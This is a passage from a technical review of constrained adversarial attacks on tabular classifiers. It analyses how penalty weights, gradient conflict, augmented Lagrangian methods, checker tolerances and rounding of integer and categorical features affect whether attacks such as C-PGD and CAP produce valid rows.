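This changes when the rule compares the ratio with another feature, which the constraint language of C-PGD allows. Take a row with the rule r = a/b, where a is fixed at 1 and b may range from 0.5 to 4. Add an artificial second rule that the average of b and r must be at least 1.5. For rows that satisfy the ratio rule exactly, the second penalty is:

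| b | r = 1/b | Shortfall of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.475 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The shortfall peaks at b = 1 and decreases in either direction. If the loss moves b from 3 to 0.8, the slope leads down to b = 0.5, where the search reaches the bound with a penalty of 0.25. The valid rows begin at b = 2.62, on the other side of the peak. Breaking the ratio rule slightly doesn't help, because raising r adds 1 to the first penalty for every 0.5 it takes off the second.

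Repair would move this row out of its false minimum. The gradient of the second rule raises b and r together. The repair function then overwrites r with 1/b but leaves b unchanged, so b continues to rise until the row is valid. False minima are therefore less of a concern in the 2022 algorithm, which repairs all non-convex rules, than in the later versions, where if-then rules and lists of values depend on their penalties.

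### Other translations of the rules

C-PGD's penalty table is one of several ways to turn logic into a differentiable function. DL2, a logic designed for machine learning, also measures a ≤ b by max(0, a − b) and also adds violations for "and". For "or", it multiplies the two violations, as *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes. Fuzzy logics instead assign each statement a degree of truth, t, between 0 (false) and 1 (true). *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) lists the operators of several of them, two of which appear here:

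| Translation | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| C-PGD (violations v) | v₁ + v₂ | min(v₁, v₂) |
| DL2 (violations v) | v₁ + v₂ | v₁ · v₂ |
| Łukasiewicz logic (truth t) | max(0, t₁ + t₂ − 1) | min(1, t₁ + t₂) |
| Product logic (truth t) | t₁ · t₂ | t₁ + t₂ − t₁ · t₂ |

DL2's product has a slope for both branches of an "or" while both are violated. In the phishing example, this leaves a small push on the "http" count even if the slash count is immutable. The product does not fix the loan example, because at 46 months |T − 36| · |T − 60| also decreases towards 36, and the four-year rule is still too weak to overcome that slope.

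Combining rules with a fuzzy "and" can work worse than summing their penalties. In Łukasiewicz logic, the truth of a conjunction is 1 minus the total violation until that total reaches 1. Beyond that point, the truth stays at zero and the gradient vanishes. With 360 rules, an average violation of about 0.3% per rule is enough to reach it. Product logic avoids this flat region, but it multiplies each rule's slope by the truth values of all the other rules, so the slopes become small when many rules fail together.

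The logics also measure the size of a violation differently. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) points out that DL2 uses the absolute difference, so 21,000 ≤ 20,000 is a thousand times as large a violation as 21 ≤ 20. A fuzzy comparison that divides the difference by the sum treats the two as equal. This choice affects the relative weight of the rules, but not whether their gradients oppose each other. Researchers developed these logics mainly to train networks, and comparisons between them do not show which would work best in an attack on a tabular model.

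### Measured conflict in neural network training

Conflict between gradients is well documented in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and the training loss is the sum of the task losses. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict alone is harmless, because following the average gradient should still reduce the total loss. They expect conflict to do harm when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high, because a step then overshoots and improves the dominant task less than estimated. When they trained a network on two robot tasks, they found these conditions in most of the conflicting steps until the network began to learn the second task.

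Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting component. When uᵢ · uⱼ is negative, it replaces uᵢ with

uᵢ − (uᵢ · uⱼ / ‖uⱼ‖²) uⱼ

which is perpendicular to uⱼ. With PCGrad, one network learned all ten tasks of a robotics benchmark, while the same training method without it learned fewer than half. For two convex losses, the method reaches either the optimum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this guarantee covers only two tasks. It also observes that PCGrad depends on projecting in random order, which casts some doubt on the idea that removing the conflicting part is always right.

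The penalties for linear rules have no curvature except at their kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. The thin wedge is an example of what happens there. Each step looks like an improvement for the broken rule but overshoots and breaks the other one. So Yu and colleagues' account could apply to C-PGD, but step length would be as much a cause of the failure as direction.

A closer parallel is the physics-informed neural network, which learns the solution of a differential equation. Its training loss adds penalties for violating the equation, the boundary conditions and the initial conditions. *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* (Wang, Teng and Perdikaris, 2020) reports that the gradients of the boundary penalty were far smaller than those of the equation penalty, and that the trained network fitted the boundary poorly. This result concerns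 the size of the gradients, and gradients of very different sizes can still point in the same direction. It therefore does not show that the gradients conflict, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that they do.

*ConFIG* (Liu, Chu and Thuerey, 2024) addresses conflicts in gradient direction by computing an update that has a positive dot product with every gradient and reduces all losses at the same rate. On four test problems, with the penalties grouped into two losses, ConFIG and PCGrad were the only methods that consistently beat ordinary training with Adam, a standard optimiser. In a toy example from the paper, minimising a simple sum of two losses gets stuck because one of them is non-convex, with several minima of its own. This is consistent with the convexity argument.

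Such a method could not have helped C-PGD in the packet-size example. The three directions there add up to zero, so their dot products with any step also add up to zero, and a step that improves one term must worsen another. Liu and colleagues prove that their update is always feasible when there are more parameters than losses. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but a table has few features, so an attack on one may not. In a toy model in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026), conflict also became harder to resolve as the number of losses grew or the number of parameters shrank.

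Recent work still finds conflict in these networks, and gains from reducing it. Hattler and colleagues found that the conflict was strongest early in training, and they reduced error by 19 to 28% by skipping the parts of Adam's update that disagreed in sign with the conflict-free direction. In *Gradient-Update Mismatch*, the optimiser received conflict-free directions, but up to 86.3% of the updates it produced were in conflict. *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (2026) rewrites the constraint terms so that they align, on the grounds that adaptive weights don't solve the underlying problem.

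It is less clear that conflict is the cause of poor results. Wang, Bhartari and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Alignment in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, introduced a score that extends the cosine to m gradients:

A = 2 · ‖ (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ ‖² − 1

The alignment score is 1 when all gradients point the same way and −1 when their directions cancel, as they do in the packet-size example. The paper identifies conflict between gradients as a critical bottleneck and finds that optimisers that use curvature reduce it and outperform Adam. But in *Einstein Fields* (2025), which trains networks to represent solutions in general relativity, Adam had about twice the alignment score of SOAP, one of these optimisers. SOAP still improved the training loss a hundredfold.

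Low alignment can even be a sign of progress. In *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow* (2026), the alignment score fell as training used up the easy improvements, although the network enforced some of its constraints exactly. At any smooth minimum of a sum, the gradients of the terms add up to zero, so some of them must conflict unless all are zero. Negative cosines at the end of a C-PGD run would therefore be weak evidence that the penalties block one another. A more useful experiment would start from the invalid outputs and minimise the penalties without the classification loss. If the violations disappeared, conflict between the penalties would not have been what kept the outputs invalid.

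The closest published result for tables is in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*. It introduces CARDIFF, an attack that alternates between PGD steps on the loss and separate steps on the constraints. On credit data, the sum of squared violations was 29.9 for plain PGD, 14.3 for C-PGD and 1.8 for CARDIFF. CARDIFF also fooled the model more often than C-PGD did. Separating the steps may explain part of the improvement, but a generative model trained on the data also guides the constraint steps, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

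## The view that the penalty weights are badly balanced

Even when the gradients of the loss and the penalties point in compatible directions, they can differ so much in size that one of them determines every step. C-PGD subtracts each penalty with a weight of 1 for every rule, row and iteration. If that weight is too small for a rule, the attack breaks the rule to increase the loss, but if it is too large, the penalty undoes the changes that would fool the model.

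There is little direct evidence on how other weights would perform. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* varies the iterations and the budget but not the weight, though the *CaFA* study includes a C-PGD run with a weight of 0.1. The argument that the weights are badly balanced therefore relies mainly on the classical theory of penalties and on attacks that learn their weights.

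### Units and slopes

A penalty is measured in the units of the features it compares. The instalment formula holds only in natural units, so suppose the software computes penalties in those units while the attack changes features scaled to run from 0 to 1. If instalments span 1,700 dollars and the number of open accounts spans 85, a move of 0.01 changes the instalment by 17 dollars and the account count by 0.85. With a weight of 1 on both rules, the same move therefore changes the instalment penalty 20 times as much as the account penalty. If the lender recorded instalments in cents, it would change it 2,000 times as much.

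Computing the penalties on rescaled features does not solve this, because a rule such as "total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt" is generally false once each feature is rescaled separately. Dividing each penalty by the size of a typical violation would work better, but choosing those sizes is equivalent to choosing weights.

The loss has no such units, but its gradient changes in size along the path. For a two-class network with the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the loss gradient is (1 − p) times the size of the raw score's gradient, where p is the probability of the correct label. This factor is 0.001 for a row that the network classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence, and 0.5 at the decision boundary. If the raw score's gradient stays the same size throughout, a weight that balances loss and penalty at the boundary is 500 times too large at the start. A row that starts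 at 60% confidence has a factor of 0.4, so two rows can need very different weights even under the same rules.

The penalties play no part in the first step, but from the second step on, any rule that the first one broke can dominate.

### What a finite weight can achieve

Let v be the violation of a rule and g the rate at which the loss rises as v grows. A quadratic penalty subtracts (ρ/2)v² from the loss, so the search comes to rest where the two slopes are equal:

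g = ρv, which gives v = g/ρ

With g = 3 and ρ = 100, the remaining violation is 0.03. For a loan amount feature with a range of 40,000 dollars, that is an error of 1,200 dollars. A larger ρ reduces the error, but no finite ρ removes it.

A very large ρ also forces the attack to take small steps. With plain gradient steps of size α, the violation changes by α(g − ρv) per iteration. It settles at g/ρ only if αρ is below 2, so the remaining violation is always larger than αg/2. The penalised loss also becomes very steep in directions that change the violation, while its slope hardly changes in directions that don't, which is called ill-conditioning.

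The lecture notes *Penalty methods* show that the product ρv approaches the rule's Lagrange multiplier (up to sign) as the search approaches the solution. The multiplier, which is 3 here, is the rate at which the best achievable loss would rise if the rule became slightly looser.

By contrast, an absolute-value penalty, λ|v|, has slope λ however small the violation is. If λ exceeds g, any violation adds more to the penalty than it gains for the attack, so the best row satisfies the rule exactly. Optimisation researchers call this an exact penalty. With several rules and one shared weight, the weight has to exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier in absolute value.

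Slides from National Tsing Hua University illustrate this with the problem of minimising x₁ + x₂ on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 2. The solution is (−1, −1), with a Lagrange multiplier of 0.5. An absolute-value penalty with weight 0.2 puts the minimum at (−2.5, −2.5), far outside the circle. Any weight above 0.5 puts it exactly at the solution. A quadratic penalty with weight 10 still leaves a constraint violation of about 0.05.

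C-PGD's penalties for equalities and inequalities are exact, so some finite weight would usually be enough to enforce the constraints. Their drawback is a kink at the boundary of the valid set. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* notes that a single minimisation often suffices with exact penalties, but that their lack of smoothness can cause complications.

### One rule at three weights

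Suppose the loss gradient is (3, 1) everywhere and a rule requires x₁ + x₂ = s. The row has a small positive violation v = x₁ + x₂ − s, and the attack takes sign steps of size α. The penalty λ|v| has gradient (λ, λ) when v is positive and (−λ, −λ) when v is negative.

| Weight λ | Loss minus penalty gradient, v > 0 | Change in v per step, v > 0 | Change in v per step, v < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | +α | +2α |
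| 2 | (1, −1) | 0 | +2α |
| 4 | (−1, −3) | −2α | +2α |

With a weight of 1, x₁ rises at every step and the violation grows until the row reaches the edge of the budget. With a weight of 2, x₁ rises and x₂ falls by the same amount, so the row moves parallel to the valid set. The loss rises at every step, but the violation never shrinks.

A weight of 4 is large enough to correct the violation, but it overshoots. If α is 0.01 and v starts at 0.005, v alternates between −0.015 and 0.005. If v started at 0.02, the next step would land on zero, but the penalty has no slope there, so the loss would push v back to 0.02. The last row is therefore valid only if the starting violation is a multiple of 2α and the run stops on the right iteration.

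The multiplier in this example is 2, because (3, 1) = 2 · (1, 1) + (1, −1), and only the (1, 1) part changes v. In theory, any weight above 2 is enough. Sign steps need a weight of at least 3, since every weight between 1 and 3 produces the same pair of signs. The L2 steps in the published C-PGD experiments already reduce the violation by 0.63α per step at a weight of 2.5, but at a weight of 4 they still move it back and forth, down by 1.26α and up by 1.40α.

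Shrinking the steps makes the bounce smaller. In the schedule that Simonetto and colleagues give for the original C-PGD, the step starts at a tenth of the budget and falls tenfold at regular intervals. By the end of a long run with a budget of 0.2, it is about 0.00000002. The rule then holds to many decimal places but not exactly, so whether the row is valid depends on the checker's tolerance.

Bouncing matters less for inequalities. If the rule were x₁ + x₂ ≤ s, overshooting would produce a valid row, so every second iteration would give a valid row and the attack would only have to save one of them. This is harder with more rules, because all of them have to hold in the same iteration. For equalities of the form f = ψ, repair makes the penalty weight largely irrelevant.

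### Signs of a wrong weight in the results

If a single badly chosen weight were the whole problem, most failed attacks should still achieve one of their two aims. A weight that is too low should produce invalid rows that the model misclassifies, and one that is too high should produce valid rows that it classifies correctly. Most failures in the 2022 credit experiment fit this pattern, but about a quarter of the loans were invalid and still correctly classified. On botnet data, more than four fifths of the outputs were both invalid and correctly classified.

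An imbalance between rules could explain rows that break a rule and still fail to fool the model. A rule with too much weight could stop the attack from increasing the model's loss, while a rule with too little weight stayed broken. Raising or lowering all the weights together would not fix that. In the 2023 results against TabTransformer on credit data, most outputs satisfied every rule but failed to fool the model, which is the opposite of what weights that are too low would produce. Those weights may have been too high, or the optimiser may have been too weak to move the rows far.

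### Searching for the weight

Research on images dealt with a simpler version of this problem. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) minimise the size of the change plus c · f, where f is at most zero exactly when the model gives the label that the attacker wants. The constraint is misclassification, so the attack has only one weight to set, c. They list seven candidates for f, including max(0, highest other score − target score), which has the same form as C-PGD's penalty for an inequality.

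Carlini and Wagner choose the weight c by a modified binary search, which in its basic form raises c after a failed attack and lowers it after a successful one. This adapts the weight to each image, but it guarantees only the best result among the values tried. Every trial is also a complete attack. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models. In that paper's comparison, the Carlini–Wagner attack used nine trials per image.

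An attack on tabular data needs a penalty weight for each rule. For the ten credit rules, trying nine values per weight gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. In its review of related work, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* describes a 2020 attack by Teuffenbach and colleagues that extends the Carlini–Wagner objective to network traffic. The attack groups features by how feasible they are to modify and gives each group a weight. These weights penalize some changes more than others, but they do not enforce relations between features.

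### Learning the weight during the attack

MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* describes two ways to make a quadratic penalty converge: let its weight grow without limit, or add a linear term whose coefficient is close to the true multiplier. An augmented Lagrangian method takes the second route and estimates the coefficient as it goes. For one equality, it maximises

ℓ − μv − (ρ/2)v²

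and after each maximisation replaces μ with μ + ρv. In the earlier example with g = 3 and ρ = 100, the method starts at μ = 0 and finds v = 0.03, as before. The update then sets μ to 0 + 100 · 0.03 = 3, which cancels the slope of the loss, and the next maximisation gives v = 0. The weight stayed finite, and there is no kink to jump over. With a curved loss, each update removes only part of the error, so the method needs several.

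As far as Rony and colleagues knew, they were the first to investigate such methods for adversarial attacks. They found the standard algorithm too slow, because it nearly solves a whole optimisation problem before each update of μ, while a typical attack has only a few hundred iterations. Their attack, ALMA, updates both the image and μ at every iteration. Every ten iterations, it also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and the constraint has improved by less than 5%.

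Updating μ this often made it spike. During a spike the penalty dominated and the change to the image grew. Rony and colleagues therefore smoothed μ by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new one. On one handwritten digit, this reduced the L2 size of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71. With 1,000 iterations, the L2 version of ALMA succeeded on every image in three datasets. On the handwritten digits, one of those datasets, the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate averaged only 40% across four models, mainly because it almost always failed against one of them.

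In the classical theory, the estimates of μ approach the true multipliers when the optimisations are nearly complete, but ALMA skips these optimisations. The evidence for ALMA therefore comes from experiments on images, with misclassification as the only learned constraint.

The worked example shows why a learned weight can be unstable. If the attack takes plain gradient steps with loss gradient (3, 1) and μ grows in proportion to v, then v changes at the rate 4 − 2μ. When μ is below 2, the violation grows, which raises μ. The violation is largest when μ reaches 2, so μ keeps rising. μ and v circle around the solution, μ = 2 and v = 0, without settling there. The quadratic term adds −2ρv to the rate at which v changes, which damps the oscillation.

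Rebalancing the weights would be less effective with sign steps, which in this example can change v only by whole multiples of α. No choice of weights can then remove a violation of α/2 unless the steps shrink.

### A separate weight for every tabular rule

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* applies an augmented Lagrangian to tables with relations between features. Its attack, here called CAP, searches for the smallest change to a row that makes the model misclassify it without breaking any rule. Each rule has its own multiplier and penalty weight, as does the misclassification requirement. All penalty weights start at 1. After each gradient step on the row, the attack raises the multipliers of broken rules in proportion to the violation and lowers those of rules that hold with room to spare. At set intervals, it can multiply the penalty weights of broken rules by a constant factor, up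 to a ceiling such as 10,000.

This describes the version that searches for one change to apply to many rows. The pseudocode for single rows raises every weight, whether or not its rule is broken. It also sets each weight to the larger of its new value and the ceiling, which would send every weight to the ceiling at the first update. The other version takes the smaller of the two, so this is probably a misprint.

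With an L2 budget of 0.4 and 300 iterations, the attacks on single rows had these success rates, in per cent:

| Dataset | CAP | MoEvA2 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (LCLD) | 45.2 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Network intrusion | 83.8 | 63.4 | 2.2 |
| Medical devices | 97.8 | 95.2 | 12.6 |
| Water treatment | 91.2 | 89.0 | 32.8 |
| Water distribution | 25.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

An attack counts as successful only if it produces a valid row, so the credit result is good evidence that a gradient attack with learned weights can satisfy relational rules. CAP's lead over MoEvA2 is less certain. With 625 iterations and a population ten times as large, MoEvA2 reached 69.4% on credit data, compared with 56.6% for CAP, although each MoEvA2 iteration took about six times as long.

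It is harder to say how much of CAP's success comes from the weights. The paper does not test C-PGD, and the only other gradient attack in the table, PGD, ignores the constraints. CAP also returns the best row it found instead of the last one, which by itself would help with bouncing. On the credit data, CAP uses Adam, while PGD has a fixed learning rate. On the medical and water datasets, CAP's penalty weights stayed at 1 and only the multipliers adapted.

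The targets also differ. The two water datasets use linear relations learned from normal data, with a margin of one standard deviation, instead of hand-written rules. The credit model is 80.67% accurate, compared with 80.27% for approving every applicant in the test set. CAP's 45.2% is therefore not comparable with the 9.85% that C-PGD achieved on a different credit model.

Few other studies of tabular attacks could have tested learned penalty weights on relations between features. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, and only 13 handled such relations along with immutable features and structural rules such as types and bounds.

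### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalty weights are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They write that a weight has no meaning on its own because it only sets the importance of one quantity relative to others that may have different units. A constraint, by contrast, states the required level directly.

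In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. With a learned multiplier, 15 of 20 learning rates hit it, and accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights in the sweep, and the paper acknowledges that a finer sweep might have found one that works. It is also practical to run more trials in an attack than in training, since each trial changes only one row.

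The critique applies only partly to C-PGD. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that penalise violations, as C-PGD does. They criticise adding the constrained quantity itself to the loss, because the loss then keeps falling as that quantity drops below the required level. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90°, subject to sin x ≤ ε. If the objective is cos x + c · sin x, no weight c gives the right answer. When c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which violates the constraint, and when c is above 1, it is at 0°, where sin x is lower than the constraint requires.

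With ε = 0.5, the right answer is 30°. A penalty like C-PGD's, c · max(0, sin x − 0.5), finds it only from some starting points. Beyond 30°, the penalised objective slopes back towards the solution only where tan x is less than c. With c = 1, a search that starts at 40° returns to 30°, but one that starts at 50° ends at 90°, where the rule is broken. The search from 50° fails even though the weight is above the classical threshold, which is the multiplier at 30°, 0.58. With c = 10, the search still fails from starting points beyond about 84°. A larger weight shrinks the region from which the search fails, but never removes it.

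The position paper also lists objections to its own view. Learned multipliers can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies need tuning. Constraints that a network satisfies on its training data may fail on new data. Training on small random batches also makes the violations noisy. These last two problems hardly affect an attack on a tabular model, which can measure every violation exactly on the row the checker will inspect.

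Plain multiplier updates do not converge on the cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues instead use a PI controller, which responds to both the current and the accumulated violation, and it reached the right answer at every level tested. Two of the three researchers wrote a follow-up paper. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proves that this controller is equivalent to an augmented Lagrangian method and so has the same guarantees. This holds only when the algorithm takes a single first-order step between multiplier updates. C-PGD's updates could fit that pattern, but its kinks, repairs and rescaled steps complicate the comparison. Both papers study the general method and neural network training, not attacks on tabular models.

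The position paper recommends enforcing constraints directly where their structure allows, and using richer solvers for problems smaller than modern network training. A row with 47 features is very small by that standard, so the paper might not advise learning multipliers for an attack on a table. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses such a solver, PyGRANSO, which handles constraints with kinks, and speeds it up by combining groups of constraints into one. Its attacks are on images, where the constraints are the pixel range, the distance and the decision boundary. Combining the 360 botnet rules in the same way would leave a single constraint, but each rule's units would still determine how much it contributes.

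## The view that valid rows are too rare and too discrete for a soft term

In practice, even well-chosen weights only bring violations close to zero, and a row that nearly satisfies a rule is still invalid. Some rules also make valid rows hard to reach. Equalities confine valid rows to thin surfaces, while whole numbers, categories and if-then rules leave gaps between them. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why established attacks on tables fail. They wrote that satisfying feature constraints can be a non-convex or even non-differentiable problem, so algorithms that rely on gradients do not create valid examples.

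### Surfaces without volume

A row with three features, each scaled from 0 to 1, is a point in a cube. The rule a ≤ b leaves half of the cube valid, but a = b leaves only a flat sheet, which has area but no volume, so a random row has zero probability of satisfying it exactly.

A checker that accepts errors up to t gives the set of valid rows a small volume. If the other features determine one feature's value, a random number between 0 and 1 falls within t of that value with probability at most 2t. For five such equalities, the number in the later credit dataset, the probability is at most (2t)⁵, or about three in a billion for t = 0.01. This helps explain why attacks that ignored the relations returned no valid loans but many valid phishing rows, since most of the phishing rules leave a large volume of valid rows.

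The small volume of the valid set matters much less to an attack that can use the constraints directly. If a row of 28 features must satisfy five independent equalities, the valid set still has 23 dimensions. The NEOS Guide's *Reduced-Gradient Methods*, part of an online reference on optimisation, describes algorithms that use the equalities to eliminate some variables and then search over the rest, without penalty weights. Repair in C-PGD also computes one feature from the others, but the gradient does not take this into account.

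Suppose a record holds the number of open accounts a, the total number of accounts b and their ratio r = a/b, with b fixed at 7. The model's loss rises by 10 per unit of r and falls by 1 per unit of a. An attack that treats a and r as independent lowers a and raises r, but repair then overwrites r with a/7. Lowering a by 1 adds 1 to the loss directly, but it also lowers r by 0.143, which reduces the loss by 1.43, so the loss falls by 0.43 overall. The reduced gradient with respect to a combines both effects, −1 + 10/7 = +0.43, so an attack that follows it correctly raises a. An attack with repair can therefore stay on the valid surface and still move in the wrong direction.

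MoEvA2 used the same penalty functions without their gradients and succeeded on nearly all of the loans, even though valid rows lie on thin surfaces. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair step from CAPGD, only the credit results got worse, which suggests that equalities of the form f = ψ are mainly a problem on credit data.

### What a tolerance means in dollars and packets

The papers define a row as valid only if every penalty is exactly zero, but computed values rarely match exactly. In the earlier example, the instalment on the 10,000-dollar loan is 332.1431 dollars before rounding, and a lender records 332.14. The genuine loan therefore breaks the formula by 0.3 cents. Even without this rounding, scaling a row for the network and converting it back can change the last stored digits. A usable checker needs either a tolerance or a formula that includes the lender's rounding.

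According to its documentation, TabularBench can allow a tolerance when checking constraints. Its "==" operator compares two expressions exactly, but a separate equality constraint accepts a tolerance. The constraint checker also accepts one, which the user sets as a single value for all the rules.

What that value means depends on the units. If the software scales a feature by z = (x − minimum)/R, where R is the feature's range, an error of t in z is an error of tR in x. GEMSEO, an optimisation library, has default tolerances of 0.01 for equalities and 0.0001 for inequalities. Applied to scaled features with the following illustrative ranges, they would allow these errors:

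| Feature | Range | Error at 0.0001 | Error at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly instalment | 1,700 dollars | 17 cents | 17 dollars |
| Loan amount | 40,000 dollars | 4 dollars | 400 dollars |
| Packets sent | 1,000,000 packets | 100 packets | 10,000 packets |

When a rule involves several features, their errors can add up. To a first approximation, if each scaled feature is off by at most t, the violation of a rule g(x) = 0 is at most

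t · Σᵢ Rᵢ |∂g/∂xᵢ|

For the instalment rule, the sum is about 3,340 dollars, using the slopes from the worked loan and ranges of 1,700 dollars for the instalment, 40,000 dollars for the amount, 2 percentage points for the monthly rate and 24 months for the term. A tolerance of 0.01 on each feature therefore allows the instalment to be off by 33 dollars.

Checking in natural units causes the opposite problem. A tolerance of 0.01 is strict for the instalment, where it means one cent, but loose for the ratio of open to total accounts if the borrower has 200 accounts, because the ratio can be wrong by the equivalent of two accounts.

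A tighter tolerance also requires a stronger quadratic penalty. In the earlier example, where the loss had a slope of 3, a tolerance of 0.01 requires a weight of at least 300 and plain gradient steps shorter than 0.0067. A tolerance of 0.0001 requires a weight of at least 30,000 and steps shorter than 0.000067. An absolute-value penalty does not need such large weights, so the claim that no penalty could enforce an equality is too strong. However, finite steps usually still leave the row slightly off the surface.

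### Rounding can break a rule that held

Whole-number features add a different problem, because a gradient attack treats them as continuous. In the account ratio example, suppose the attack ends at a = 3.4, b = 7 and r = 0.486. The relaxed rule (the same rule applied to fractional values) holds to three decimals, since 3.4/7 = 0.4857. But a borrower cannot have 3.4 open accounts, so the attack rounds a to 3. The ratio should then be 3/7 = 0.429, but r is still 0.486, an error of 0.057.

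Rounding a changes a/b by up to 0.5/b, which is 0.071 for seven accounts but only 0.005 for 100. A tighter penalty cannot prevent this error because the penalty was already almost zero before rounding.

Recomputing r after rounding gives a valid row, (3, 7, 0.429), but it may no longer fool the model. If the model changes its decision at r = 0.45, the relaxed row crosses the boundary but the repaired row does not. Rounding a up to 4 would give 0.571 and keep the misclassification. With seven accounts, r must be a multiple of 1/7, so the attack has eight possible ratios, and the one nearest the relaxed value does not always work best.

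Rounding can also violate constraints on sums of whole numbers. The values 2.4, 2.4 and 4.8 satisfy "total = first count + second count", but they round to 2, 2 and 5, which do not.

Rounding never breaks a plain comparison between two whole-number features, such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts" or "host name no longer than the address". If a ≤ b, then a rounded to the nearest whole number is no larger than b rounded the same way. But inequalities with large coefficients can fail after rounding. Simonetto and colleagues mention a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes in the botnet data, which implies that the bytes cannot exceed 1,500 times the number of packets. A record with 2.4 packets and 3,600 bytes meets this limit exactly. After rounding, it has two packets, which can carry only 3,000 bytes, so it is 600 bytes over the limit.

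### Categories and permitted values

A categorical feature has no meaningful values between its categories. *CaFA* gives the example of a feature that is 1 if a web page uses the "mailto" function and 0 if it does not. A gradient attack may set this feature to 0.5, which no page can have.

Networks usually receive a category in one-hot form, as a list of zeros with a single 1. Home ownership, for example, might have the columns rent, own and mortgage, with (1, 0, 0) for a tenant. An attack could change this to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), which still adds up to 1 and keeps every column within its bounds. Rounding each column separately gives (0, 0, 0), which doesn't represent any category. Choosing the largest entry gives (1, 0, 0), which undoes the attack's change.

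The perturbation budget may rule out a change of category. Switching from one category to another changes two columns by 1 each, which is an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. If these columns count fully towards the distance, the budget of 0.5 in the 2024 experiments allows mixtures of categories but not a switch. The loss can still be highest at a mixture, so the gradient may keep moving the row towards changes that cannot produce a successful attack.

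The loan term works in the same way. The LCLD rules require it to be 36 or 60 months, the two ends of the feature's range. When the feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, switching between them is a change of length 1, twice the 2024 budget, so an attack that starts at 36 months can reach 48 at most. TabularBench's documentation shows how to add 48 months as a third permitted value, but moving there would use the entire budget.

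Consider a loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month, where the only permitted terms are 36 and 60 months. The instalment formula gives 332.14 dollars over 36 months and 222.44 over 60. An instalment of 263.34 dollars also satisfies the formula, but only with a 48-month term, which is not permitted. With the amount and rate fixed, no valid instalment lies between the two permitted ones.

An applicant who can change the amount has more freedom. Borrowing about 7,930 dollars over 36 months also gives an instalment of 263.34, and with the feature ranges above, this loan is only about 0.07 from the original in scaled distance. The valid loans therefore form two smooth surfaces, one for each term, and a gradient attack can move far along the surface where it starts. Rounding even helps here, since it returns a term that has drifted to 36.02 months to 36.

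### If-then rules that switch at zero

In the phishing data's if-then rule, "a ≤ 0 or b > 0", a is the "http" count and b is the slash count. Three relaxed rows show how rounding affects the rule:

| a ("http") | b (slashes) | Relaxed penalty | After rounding | Valid after rounding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 and 0 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 and 1 | Yes |

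All three have a penalty of zero, so the gradient does not steer the attack toward the rows that remain valid. This happens because the threshold is zero, and even a fraction of a slash exceeds it.

Writing the rule as "a ≤ 0 or b ≥ 1" removes this error. The rule means the same as before for whole numbers, but the middle row now has a penalty of min(0.7, 0.7) = 0.7. Any relaxed row with zero penalty stays valid after rounding, because a count of zero stays zero and a count of at least 1 stays at least 1. The "or" can still create false minima, but a soft penalty can avoid the rounding failure, which comes from how the rule is written.

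### When to round

Rounding only once, at the end, lets the attack progress in small steps, but the search then evaluates the model and the penalties on fractional values. Rounding at every iteration keeps the values whole but can stop the search. If a feature starts at 3 and each gradient step adds 0.4, rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 3 after every step.

A straight-through gradient avoids this by keeping two versions of the feature. The model receives the rounded value, while the attack updates a hidden, unrounded copy. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the method replaces that slope with 1 when it computes the gradient. For steps of 0.4, the three approaches give these values:

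| Step | Round at the end | Round in the loop | Straight-through: hidden copy | Straight-through: model input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.6, then 5 | 3 | 4.6 | 5 |

The substitute slope is only a guess at how the loss changes at the next whole number. The gradient at 3 may point upwards even if the loss is lower at 4, and an unrounded copy near 3.5 can make the input switch back and forth between 3 and 4.

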